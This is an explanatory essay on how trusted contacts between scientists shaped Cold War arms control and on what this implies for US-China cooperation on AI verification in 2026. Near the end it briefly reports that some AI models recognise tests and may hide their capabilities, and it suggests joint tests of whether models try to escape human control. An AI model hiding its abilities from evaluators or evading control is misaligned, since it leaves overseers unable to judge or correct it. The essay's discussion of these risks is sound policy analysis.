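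People also had other reasons to support the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that its creators and supporters served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. A Soviet general who expected the American system to be better than his own could favor a limit without caring about stability. The treaty is therefore evidence that the scientists' idea became policy in both countries, but not of how much their persuasion contributed.

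### Why access works differently in different countries

American and Soviet scientists were still meeting in the early 1980s, but their meetings achieved much less. Risse-Kappen (1994) offers an explanation in *Ideas do not float freely*. He argues that people who carry ideas across borders need access to the political system of the country they want to influence, and partners there who can build a coalition large and powerful enough to get a policy adopted.

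His main example is common security, the idea that in a nuclear age no country in the East-West conflict can be safe unless its rivals feel safe too. West German Social Democrats and European peace researchers developed it in the late 1970s. Egon Bahr, a Social Democrat, brought it to the Palme Commission, a group of mostly retired statesmen from around the world led by the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. The commission began work in 1980 and published its report in 1982. Its Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov, who headed the Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada.

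In the Soviet Union, a few leaders made the decisions and chose whom to listen to. Outsiders gained little by winning over legislators or newspapers, since neither could force the leadership to do anything. Risse writes that before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, exchanges between Western advocates of these ideas and Soviet policy experts had almost no effect on Soviet foreign policy. Once a leader was willing to listen, though, there were few others to persuade. In February 1986, Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual.

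The United States had the opposite problem. Experts could easily find someone sympathetic in Congress, several government departments, the press or campaign groups. But power was so divided that one sympathetic office could not deliver a policy, and a coalition formed on one issue often broke up on the next. West Germany was somewhere in between. Its parties, churches and trade unions were slower to take up new ideas than an American senator might be, but they were used to working toward lasting agreements.

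| Country | Ways in for experts | What they needed next | What became of common security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Few, all near the top | The leader's agreement | It influenced policy less than four years after the Palme report |
| West Germany | Parties, then churches and trade unions | A consensus across the main parties | It became a shared belief after about ten years |
| United States | Many, especially in Congress | A coalition across divided institutions | It remained a minority view |

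Simple arithmetic shows why easy access and a slow response go together. Suppose a scientist has an even chance of persuading any one powerful office. If one office decides everything, her chances of being heard and of succeeding are both 50 percent. If there are five such offices, each deciding independently, the chance that at least one listens is about 97 percent, but the chance that all five agree is about 3 percent. Even if she needs only four of the five, her chance of success is about 19 percent.

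In practice, government offices do not decide separately, and this can help the scientist because a popular movement can push several of them at once. Risse describes how Ronald Reagan's administration shut out American arms control experts when it took office in 1981. The campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons, together with pressure from European allies, then revived arms control. The experts already had their arguments but needed a mass movement to give them a new audience, and they got back into policymaking mainly through Congress.

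Because power in the United States is divided, adopting a new policy takes a coalition, and so does removing an existing limit. When Reagan's plans for missile defense threatened the ABM Treaty, arms control experts joined European allies and members of Congress, including Senator Sam Nunn, in defending it, and the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. Risse considers the treaty's survival probably these experts' greatest success in the United States. They failed to get the same political system to adopt common security.

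The political scientist Jeff Checkel added the question of timing by applying the idea of a policy window to Soviet foreign policy. A policy window is a period when a failure or a new leader makes a government look for new ideas. People with a proposal ready can then achieve in months what they could not achieve in years. Risse reports Checkel's finding that researchers at a Moscow institute for world economics reached Gorbachev through advisers such as Aleksandr Yakovlev and convinced him to stop analyzing world politics only as a struggle between classes. On military questions, natural scientists and Arbatov's researchers, who met Westerners regularly, had more influence.

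Risse's account would be circular if the only evidence that a leader was open to new ideas were that he adopted them. Risse has some independent evidence for Gorbachev, whose plans for the Soviet economy and political system already resembled those of the European Social Democrats who promoted common security. But before 1985 it would have been hard to predict from that evidence which ideas Gorbachev would accept, and it is just as hard today to tell which rising official in Beijing or Washington will be open to new ideas.

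The change in the Soviet system provides a better test. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy in the 1980s, including on missile defense. As the country opened up after 1989, they became freer to promote their policies but less able to get the government to carry them out. This is what we would expect if the access argument is right, and it is striking because the comparison is within one country over a few years. It is not a clean experiment, since the Soviet economy and then the Soviet state were also collapsing.

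### From closed years to Gorbachev's advisers

Around 1980, relations between American and Soviet scientists were poor. The Soviet government had sent the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov into internal exile, and many Americans joined a partial boycott of scientific contacts in protest. Some meetings continued, and from June 1981 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences met a group from the Soviet Academy to discuss arms control.

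Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, soon became the central figure on the Soviet side. He had succeeded Artsimovich as head of the fusion program and Millionshchikov as vice president of the Academy, the two jobs that had mattered in the ABM story. He also knew Americans well. His program worked with Western fusion laboratories, and he had often visited the one at Princeton, where von Hippel taught. He wore a Princeton tie when he first welcomed von Hippel to Moscow.

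In March 1983, Reagan announced the plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to make nuclear missiles useless by defending against them. Soviet scientists were puzzled, because American physicists had spent years telling them that such a defense was impossible. Several wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds. Von Hippel, who chaired the FAS, says it was the only group to reply directly. The FAS told them its view had not changed, and in November it sent a delegation to Moscow despite the boycott.

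Velikhov had by then set up a Committee of Soviet Scientists. He told von Hippel that he wanted to teach a new generation, himself included, about arms control. He also wanted to repeat the old conversation with the roles reversed, with Soviet scientists trying to convince Washington, through American scientists, that missile defense was a mistake.

Scientists had more influence in this period than Risse suggests. In early 1983, Velikhov discussed a ban on weapons against satellites with the American physicist Richard Garwin and others. That August, the Soviet government stopped testing such weapons without waiting for the United States, and it proposed a treaty at the United Nations that borrowed a good deal from a draft by American scientists. Von Hippel thinks the discussions helped persuade Moscow. This happened a year and a half before Gorbachev took power, and the ABM Treaty dates from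 Brezhnev's time. Evidently a closed leadership could listen to scientists, at least on a narrow technical question, without wanting to reform the country.

The Americans did not know how well connected their host, Velikhov, was. Von Hippel learned only later that Velikhov had belonged to Gorbachev's circle of advisers in 1983 and 1984. When Gorbachev became leader, Velikhov could speak to him directly. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian at Arbatov's institute, could reach him through Velikhov and others. They held senior posts and had a personal connection to the new leader. Risse adds that Gorbachev needed advice from outside the military, and few other people in the country could give it.

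Von Hippel contrasts two meetings in Moscow in April 1986. In the first, he went with a delegation of foreign legislators to see the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two sides exchanged polite statements over tea, and von Hippel could not tell whether anything had come of it. He then suggested that they see Velikhov, who began by asking whether the visitors had any good ideas. The two men agreed that day to organize a workshop, which took place in Moscow the following month.

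The clearest effect on Soviet policy concerned SDI. The Soviet military and its laboratories had their own plans for laser defenses, and in 1983 Velikhov, an expert on powerful lasers, led a critical review of them. The following year, a group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin recommended what they called an asymmetric response. If the Americans put defenses in space, the Soviet Union should not copy them, because it could defeat them with much cheaper countermeasures. Garwin had helped the Soviet scientists understand the weaknesses of the American proposals. In September 1985, Gorbachev called missile defense "sheer fantasy" in an interview with *Time* magazine, and over the next two years his government phased out most of its own programs of this kind.

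This advice worked because it made restraint less dangerous. In the earlier worked example, if scientists showed that a cheating rival could do only 1 unit of harm instead of 6, the confidence a government needed before holding back would fall from 60 percent to 20 percent. Gorbachev's advisers had told him that he could cope if Reagan built space weapons, so he did not have to trust Reagan to give them up.

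The same scientists had far less success in Washington. Their book on the weaknesses of SDI appeared in Russian and English in 1986, but von Hippel judges that their direct effect on the American debate was negligible. Their indirect effect came through Gorbachev. Supporters of SDI had argued that the Soviets would deploy missile defenses first if the United States did not hurry, and his announcement that he would not compete weakened that argument. Criticism from Americans such as Garwin had more influence on Congress, which eventually limited SDI to research and development.

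Access also mattered in the argument over tanks. In the 1980s, Western European researchers developed the idea of "nonoffensive defense," arranging an army so that it could resist an invasion but not easily launch one. A Pugwash working group discussed the idea from 1984, and Kokoshin took it up. In October 1987, at his urging, von Hippel and three of the Europeans wrote to Gorbachev to recommend it. A year later, an American group proposed that Moscow start by withdrawing 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 5,000. Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, had agreed that bold steps were necessary.

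Gorbachev had answered the 1987 letter by saying that its proposals were much like his own thinking. Perhaps he was being polite, but he may also have already decided on something similar. Von Hippel says he knew that the Soviet reformers were using him to lend foreign support to their own proposals. He suspects he was useful partly because his organization's name suggested that he spoke for all American scientists, when it was a small group in Washington.

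A skeptic could conclude that leaders pick experts who already agree with them, so that access reflects a change of course the experts did little to cause. Some evidence points the other way. Gorbachev had few firm views on foreign policy before he took office, and Soviet specialists were at first hostile to nonoffensive defense, so the idea still had to win support. Risse thinks it is impossible to tell how far the ideas persuaded Gorbachev and how far they helped him justify what he wanted. Gorbachev would probably have sought better relations with the West anyway, and the scientists probably had more influence on what he offered. Historians still dispute how much any of this did to end the Cold War.

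Velikhov's story is sometimes cited as a reason to keep talking when talks seem useless. The Americans who went to Moscow in 1983 were getting to know a man who would soon advise the country's leader, and if they had waited until 1985 they would have started from nothing. But people remember Velikhov because his patron rose to power. Other foreign scientists must have spent the same years cultivating Soviet colleagues who never came near power, and nobody has counted them.

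### How far the evidence goes beyond famous cases

Historians tend to study talks that seem to have produced results. Talks that changed nothing leave less of a record, so a list of successes is weak evidence of how often experts succeed. Kraft and colleagues add that Pugwash's influence is hard to assess because it worked informally, governments still keep many of the relevant papers secret, and its effect may have been indirect, through the general climate of opinion. Some critics have described Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. If these critics were right, access would have worked in the wrong direction, with trusted scientists carrying Moscow's views to Western publics.

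One remedy is to compare cases systematically. Evangelista does this for nuclear testing, conventional forces and missile defense under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev. In notes to his 1995 article, he explains that he chose cases with and without foreign advocates, with and without windows of opportunity, and with moderate and hard-line results. This is a much better design than a collection of successes. But the cases all come from one country, and the leaders and the state of the world changed along with experts' access.

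Statistical work on mediation covers more conflicts. Böhmelt (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Tracks of Diplomacy Strategies in Third-Party Interventions*, compared official and unofficial mediation in disputes. Official mediators were more effective than unofficial ones, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. This fits the idea that unofficial contacts need a connection to someone with power, but it is only indirect evidence about scientists, who are not mediators. Governments may also turn to unofficial mediators in the most hopeless disputes, which would make those mediators look less effective than they are.

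Only an experiment can rule out the possibility that leaders listen to experts who tell them what they want to hear. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments of this kind in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

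Because the mayors who got the information were chosen at random, their earlier opinions cannot explain the difference. The experiment therefore shows that access to research can change what an elected leader does. But the policy was a very easy one to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money, and a mayor who regrets them can stop sending them. No rival city gains if the research is wrong. A president who holds back a military technology on expert advice risks a loss that he may not be able to undo, and he has officials whose job is to warn him about it. A briefing could affect such a decision by much less than 10 points, or by more where leaders feel less sure what to do, and we cannot tell which from the Brazilian results.

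### Access between Washington and Beijing in 2026

China's political system today is closer to Risse's Soviet case than to his American one. If his argument carries over, a Chinese scientist who wants to pass on a foreign friend's warning about AI mainly needs to reach the top leadership or someone who advises it, as Xue Lan does at the State Council. An American scientist can quickly find a sympathetic member of Congress, but may then spend years trying to bring the White House, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and Congress to the same view. The two governments could easily be ready to accept a limit at different times, but both must be ready at the same time for them to agree on one.

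Unofficial talks on AI between China and the West are plentiful. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who is now a fellow at GovAI, a research center on AI governance, cites a count of 12 such "Track II" dialogues. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, he published a small poll to compare how people in these talks and the officials they hope to influence see the same agenda. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people who work on Track II talks or AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for its value and for the chance that governments could make meaningful progress on it.

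Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but differed on whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance. One was nuclear risk, on which the presidents had already reached their 2024 agreement about human control. The other was using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software, the freely available code that much of the world's computing relies on. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics included AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the risks from non-state groups.

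The officials had reasons to be pessimistic. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the American defense secretary tried to use a crisis line between the two countries, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China had suspended several dialogues the year before, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. People who have watched talks end this way may be better judges of what is feasible, but they may also have trouble imagining a different outcome. The Track II participants also have a reason for bias, since they have a stake in believing that their work can succeed.

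Thirteen people cannot show which of these explanations is right. Kimmel found the officials through his own professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals, so neither group is a representative sample. If one of the seven officials had changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. All seven were American and had left government, so they were no longer the people a scientist would have to persuade. They were also predicting how talks would go, which experienced people can get wrong. American negotiators polled after the Glassboro summit in 1967 might well have rated a treaty on missile defense as unlikely, but Nixon and Brezhnev signed one five years later.

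## The case for turning trust into costly and checkable acts

A scientist who reaches a leader can usually offer only an opinion about the rival. People who take the third view agree with realists that such opinions are weak evidence, but they see another use for trust. Scientists who trust each other can plan an experiment together, agree on the instruments and let each other's teams into places that outsiders never see. Their governments can then judge the results, and the risks each side took to get them, without judging anyone's sincerity.

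### A realist argument for holding back

Some realists support this approach. In a 1994 article, "Realists as Optimists", the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that cooperation can be a form of self-help. He restates the reasoning in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003). A state that wants security should consider every means of getting it, including not only arms races but also limiting its own forces and using institutions to make cooperation safer and signal that its motives are benign.

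Information is central to his argument. If rational states wanted only security and knew this about each other, they would have no reason to race. The security dilemma therefore depends on uncertainty about motives, and what a state learns about its rival can ease or worsen the dilemma. A state that arms against a frightened rival may end up less safe than if it had visibly held back.

Mearsheimer objects that Glaser's theory is normative, in that it prescribes what states should do without explaining what they actually do. The objection matters little to an adviser who wants to know what would work, but it is a good reason to doubt that governments will take the advice.

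In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side take a small conciliatory step on its own, invite a response, and take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocated. He called this "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", or GRIT. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, he wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, and President John F. Kennedy knew the book when he made his overture to Moscow in 1963.

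Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, give almost the opposite advice, that governments that want a rival to reciprocate should choose steps that are costly and hard to reverse. A reversible step is safer but persuades less, which is the Goldilocks problem again.

Checking can ease the problem by making the same act worthwhile for an honest state but not for a cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any state that lets in foreign instruments loses 1 in secrecy. If the rival responds by holding back, an honest state gains 3, and a cheat gains 5 by taking advantage. A cheat that gets caught gains nothing and loses another 10. If the chance of being caught is 10%, a cheat expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5 and will let the instruments in. If the chance is 40%, it expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 − 1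 = −2 and will refuse. An honest state still gains 3 − 1 = 2 by letting them in.

An honest state would refuse too if the harm from lost secrecy exceeded 3. It would also refuse if the instruments wrongly indicated cheating one time in five and a false accusation meant a loss of 10, because its expected payoff would then be 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.6. So the instruments have to detect cheating and rarely implicate honest states, while revealing little else. Trust between scientists helps here because designing such instruments requires each side to know a good deal about the other's equipment and worries.

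### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

In June 1985, within months of coming to power, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to propose that both countries stop testing nuclear weapons. On July 28 he declared that the Soviet Union would stop on its own from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. He extended the moratorium several times, and it lasted about 19 months.

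Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests risked letting Soviet weapons designers fall behind, since the United States carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted. He could take that risk because he had replaced senior foreign policy officials with people closer to his own views and had strengthened a commission that brought the party, the military, the KGB, the foreign ministry and the arms industry together on arms control. The two governments had not agreed on a way to check the moratorium, so Washington had to rely on its own monitoring from a distance.

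Reagan declined to join the moratorium, telling reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a joint halt would keep Americans from catching up. The United States was in the middle of a nuclear modernization program, while the Soviet one had slowed. American officials also remembered that Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and abruptly started again three years later. Many of them took Gorbachev's moratorium for propaganda because he announced it publicly the day after he wrote to Reagan about it.

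They had some reason to be suspicious. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet paper, written to prepare for the 1986 Reykjavik summit, on how test limits could hold back American work on space weapons. And if the Soviet Union had nothing left to test, as Reagan thought, a hostile leader could have stopped testing as easily as a friendly one. The moratorium became harder to dismiss as Gorbachev kept renewing it while American tests went on.

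Reagan countered by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. His administration rushed to issue the invitation before Gorbachev's public announcement, and the Soviet news agency TASS called the American offer a distraction. Each government treated the other's offer as a publicity stunt.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists tried to supply the missing checks. In October 1985, Velikhov suggested at a conference in Copenhagen that they build a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan, which he presented on May 22, 1986, at the Moscow workshop that Velikhov and von Hippel had organized.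 Under his plan, NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences would jointly run seismic stations around each country's main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. Within six days, Velikhov had obtained his government's approval for the basic idea and signed an agreement.

Cochran (1987) says in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened on July 9, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometers from the test site.

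The Communist Party leadership formally approved the work on the day the first station opened. In *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), the party's Central Committee accepted a memo signed by the foreign minister, the defense minister and others, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side, and ordered an interview with him in *Pravda* and a television report featuring the American scientists. In the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*, published a month after the agreement, an American seismologist said he strongly suspected that the Soviets had more than scientific motives. He still expected the experiments to be valuable, reasonably, because the Soviet wish for publicity did not change what a seismometer recorded.

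The stations monitored fast vibrations, which help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In September 1979, a Norwegian array had recorded a Soviet test of only half a kiloton and a distant earthquake at almost the same time. The earthquake dominated the slower vibrations, but at 3.2 to 5.2 hertz the test stood out as a tall, narrow spike. In Kazakhstan, the team planned to put its most sensitive instruments in boreholes up to 100 meters deep, away from surface noise.

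Cochran cited a calculation that 40 such stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above 1 kiloton even if the Soviets tried to muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavern. The first readings from Kazakhstan were consistent with the calculation's assumptions.

The stations could also protect the Soviet Union from false accusations. Rock deep under the Kazakh site weakens seismic waves less than rock under Nevada does, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. American officials had not fully corrected for this, and had accused Moscow of breaking the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Cochran said the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

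Moscow gave up some secrecy by letting Americans work near a nuclear test site, but it kept control over what they could record. When it resumed testing in February 1987, after an American test that month, it had the stations switched off around each explosion. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to oversee the shutdown and the sealing of the instruments. Restarting them was slow, so the stations were off about half the time over the next two months. Even so, NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before. The stations could also still serve their main purpose of showing that nobody could test in secret.

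The US government was less welcoming. It approved the export of the instruments in little more than a week, but it would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the method it preferred for measuring explosions. The Soviets refused. They doubted CORRTEX would work if a country tried to cheat, and they did not want to reopen a treaty that both countries had signed. Without the visit to the test site, the seismologists could stay in the country for only seven days. Working in California, they used slides, rock samples and maps to help choose the sites. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to travel and do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States. Soviet seismologists first worked in Nevada two years after the first Kazakh station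 opened.

Congress was more receptive than the administration. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate.

In 1987 Velikhov took an American group, including three members of the House, to one of the stations and then to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Washington had said the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was unsuitable for directing a missile defense, but it was an early-warning radar in a place where the treaty did not allow one. Two years later Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and the Soviet government began to tear the radar down. A visit staged only for propaganda would not have confirmed an American accusation, as Velikhov's did.

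### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments later ran an experiment of their own. In 1987 they sent specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva to help diplomats agree on how to verify the 150-kiloton limit. Under the solution described in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, each country would explode a bomb at its own test site while both measured the yield. Shevardnadze and the American secretary of state, George Shultz, signed the plan in 1988.

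CORRTEX estimates a bomb's yield from how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock, which it tracks with a cable buried near the bomb. Using it on a rival's test meant bringing people and heavy equipment very close to the bomb. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, Soviet specialists toured the Nevada site in January 1988, and the Americans proposed using a 110,000-pound drill rig at Semipalatinsk. Each side therefore risked showing the other's weapons scientists more than it intended.

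The first test took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second was planned for Semipalatinsk in September. On the day of the first test, Reagan said the purpose was to agree on effective ways to verify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). The United States and the Soviet Union ratified that treaty and a related one on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1990, more than a decade after signing them.

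This time Washington took part fully, but the experiment supported a much weaker form of restraint than the moratorium. CORRTEX did not work well below 75 kilotons, so it could help enforce a 150-kiloton limit, under which both countries could go on testing, but it could not verify a ban. It also depended on honest information from the host. Cochran had warned that if inspectors were unsure about the rock and the layout, their yield estimate could be off by a factor of two or more.

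### A nuclear warhead on the Black Sea

The Soviets wanted arms control to cover cruise missiles launched from ships, because American ones could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe. American negotiators replied that inspectors could not tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without being too intrusive. In 1988 Cochran and Velikhov agreed to test that claim in another experiment, using radiation detectors. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov got the use of the *Slava*, the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, for one day, July 5, 1989.

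The Soviets loaded a nuclear-armed cruise missile into one of the ship's launchers. The plutonium in a warhead includes a little plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own and give off neutrons. A Soviet detector strapped to a helicopter picked up these neutrons from as far as 70 meters away. On the ship, Cochran and the American physicist Steve Fetter measured the warhead's gamma rays with an American instrument, and a Soviet physicist took similar measurements with a Soviet one.

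The Soviet military took a real risk by letting foreigners measure a warhead's gamma rays, which can reveal information about its contents. The Soviet side also showed how good its helicopter detector was. Its physicists later told the Americans that they had flown the system over American nuclear-armed ships.

Moscow kept opening secret sites. Right after the experiment, Velikhov took Americans to a closed city that made plutonium for weapons, and then to a laser site in Kazakhstan that a Pentagon publication had described as part of a secret Soviet counterpart to SDI. The Americans found only low-powered lasers there. Washington was still not convinced that checking warheads was worthwhile. When American and Soviet scientists proposed a way to verify that a country was dismantling its warheads, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to do its own study. The department did not dispute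 the method but questioned its usefulness, since nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many warheads the country had.

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and Gorbachev responded in kind eight days later. Bidgood and Revill attribute Bush's decision mainly to his worries about Soviet control of nuclear weapons after the attempted coup that August and his wish to save money. He planned to go ahead whatever Moscow did, so he did not need a way to inspect Soviet ships first.

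### Acts that could do this for AI

In 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study that applied the theory of costly signals to AI. More recently, Bucknall and colleagues assessed whether cooperation in four areas would speed up dangerous AI, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They found research on verification and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

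The table compares four possible acts. The costs are judgments, because the United States and China have little experience of carrying out such acts together.

| Act | Who could do it | Cost to an honest state | Extra cost to a dishonest state | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring computing power and allowing spot checks | Governments, with records from chipmakers and data centers | Reveals its industrial strengths and shortages | Has to hide chips and keep false records consistent | Where data centers are and how they are protected |
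| Admitting outside testers | Frontier labs, with their government's permission | Takes staff time and may delay a release | Testers may find an ability it has denied | The model itself and ways to get the most out of it |
| Joint tests of agreed hazards | Government AI evaluators and research institutes | May produce embarrassing results | Has to fake results on tests that its rival helped design | Weapons knowledge and weak points in software |
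| Joint research on verification | Universities, institutes and chip companies | Takes money and time | Little at first, but cheating gets harder later | Chip designs and their flaws |

A rival government has little reason to believe a country's declaration of its computing power unless someone can check it. Suppose a country declares 100 data centers and is breaking its promises at ten of them. Inspectors who visit ten at random have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one violation. But they would miss any offending site that the country left off the list, so they would also need to trace where advanced chips go. An honest declaration would be awkward for Beijing, because Washington could use it to judge how well American export controls were working.

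Timing would matter, as it did in 1985. If China promised to stay below a level of computing power that export controls already kept it from reaching, Washington could reply, as Reagan did, that the other side was giving up nothing. Beijing could say the same if the United States offered a pause just after finishing a stronger model. Bidgood and Revill advise states to act when both sides are at similar stages of building up their forces. That may be hard to arrange in AI, because each new model can change who is ahead.

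Outside testing would be a stronger signal, but recent events suggest it would be hard to arrange. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and it gave selected organizations access so they could protect their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that no Chinese institution was among them and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. It later lifted the controls on one model, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

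Testers from a third country might be easier to accept. A secure testing environment could also help if it let testers run private questions on a model without copying it. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations that keep test data private. They also warn that the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance can help a rival improve its own models.

The two countries would have to agree on what to test before they could run joint tests. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on concerns such as reliability and openness toward users. They collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's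 order on AI, which was an important part of the American material. Two governments can also use the same words for a risk but disagree about how to measure it.

Joint AI tests on the safest subjects are unlikely to reveal much about either government's intentions. If the two countries tested chatbots for false statements, they would expose few secrets, but a hostile government could take part while giving up almost nothing. They would learn more about each other by testing whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but they would also expose more. One possible compromise is to test whether models try to escape human control, since the questions need not include weapons knowledge and neither government benefits from losing control of its own AI.

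Scientists from both countries already agree that such tests matter. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list them among the research priorities in that year's Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They think research on managing AI's risks often serves the interests of competing countries, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property.

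Joint research on verification is a weak signal because it requires little sacrifice, but it could strengthen later signals by making cheating more likely to be caught. Scientists from both sides may also trust a tool more if they develop it together. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a partner could secretly build in a flaw and use it later to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

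### Whether software leaves enough to inspect

R Street's argument that nobody could verify an AI treaty has force because an AI model is a file that someone can copy, whereas a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away. If a government promised not to use a model for cyberattacks, inspectors at a data center might see the same chips doing what looked like the same work whether or not the promise was kept. And if a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no government can take them back.

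Testing the models themselves is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that some can recognize a test and may hide what they can do, so an honest lab could report a reassuring but wrong result. The seismologists in Kazakhstan had to worry that a government might cheat, but not that the rock would behave differently when measured.

The objection is weaker for limits on building the largest models, because building them requires many advanced chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could look for these much as they once measured battleships. Any limit would still need updating as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing power. Confirming a claim is also easier than discovering the truth from nothing. For example, researchers are working on ways to check whether a developer trained a model on the data it says it used. Bucknall and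 colleagues say that methods for checking how people use AI chips are still at an early stage, and such methods would have to withstand physical tampering.

Research also changes what inspectors can check. In 1963 the superpowers left underground tests out of their test ban partly because American opponents exaggerated how well a cavern could hide an explosion. High-frequency seismology later weakened that argument. But seismologists could learn from many nuclear tests, while researchers on AI verification have no comparable record of real agreements and attempts to cheat.

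Better verification would not help if a government did not want the limit. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, write that unreliable monitoring was both a reason for distrust and a pretext for delay. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing as long as its security depended on nuclear weapons, an argument that would have applied even with perfect seismometers. A government that believes its security depends on having the strongest AI could likewise reject a limit that inspectors could easily check.

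### The case for keeping exchange outside negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want technical experts from both governments to meet often and share ways to test AI models and reduce risks. They think the governments should not bargain over AI restraint for now, so neither side would adopt a safety measure or hold back a model in return for a concession. They call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Shared red lines might come later, once a gradual process had restored some trust.

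MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement by the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons as their model. In their account, each government wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. They also point to the 2024 talks in Geneva, to which the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. To prevent a repeat, they want to keep export controls and China's support for open models out of the new talks.

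This plan needs little trust, because each government does only what it wants to do anyway. It could work well for tasks such as fixing security holes in software that both countries use. But it cannot produce restraint that is worthwhile only if the rival holds back too, as in the earlier example about Washington and Beijing. A government that planned to cheat could share its methods as easily as an honest government could.

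The history partly supports both sides of this argument. Gorbachev stopped testing without a deal, and NRDC set up its stations outside official talks. The Brookings plan would have allowed much of this, and it would allow joint research on verification today. But the Joint Verification Experiment came out of a negotiation, and the treaties that followed bound both countries. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants AI talks to aim for something similar, with constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American abilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect from the next round.

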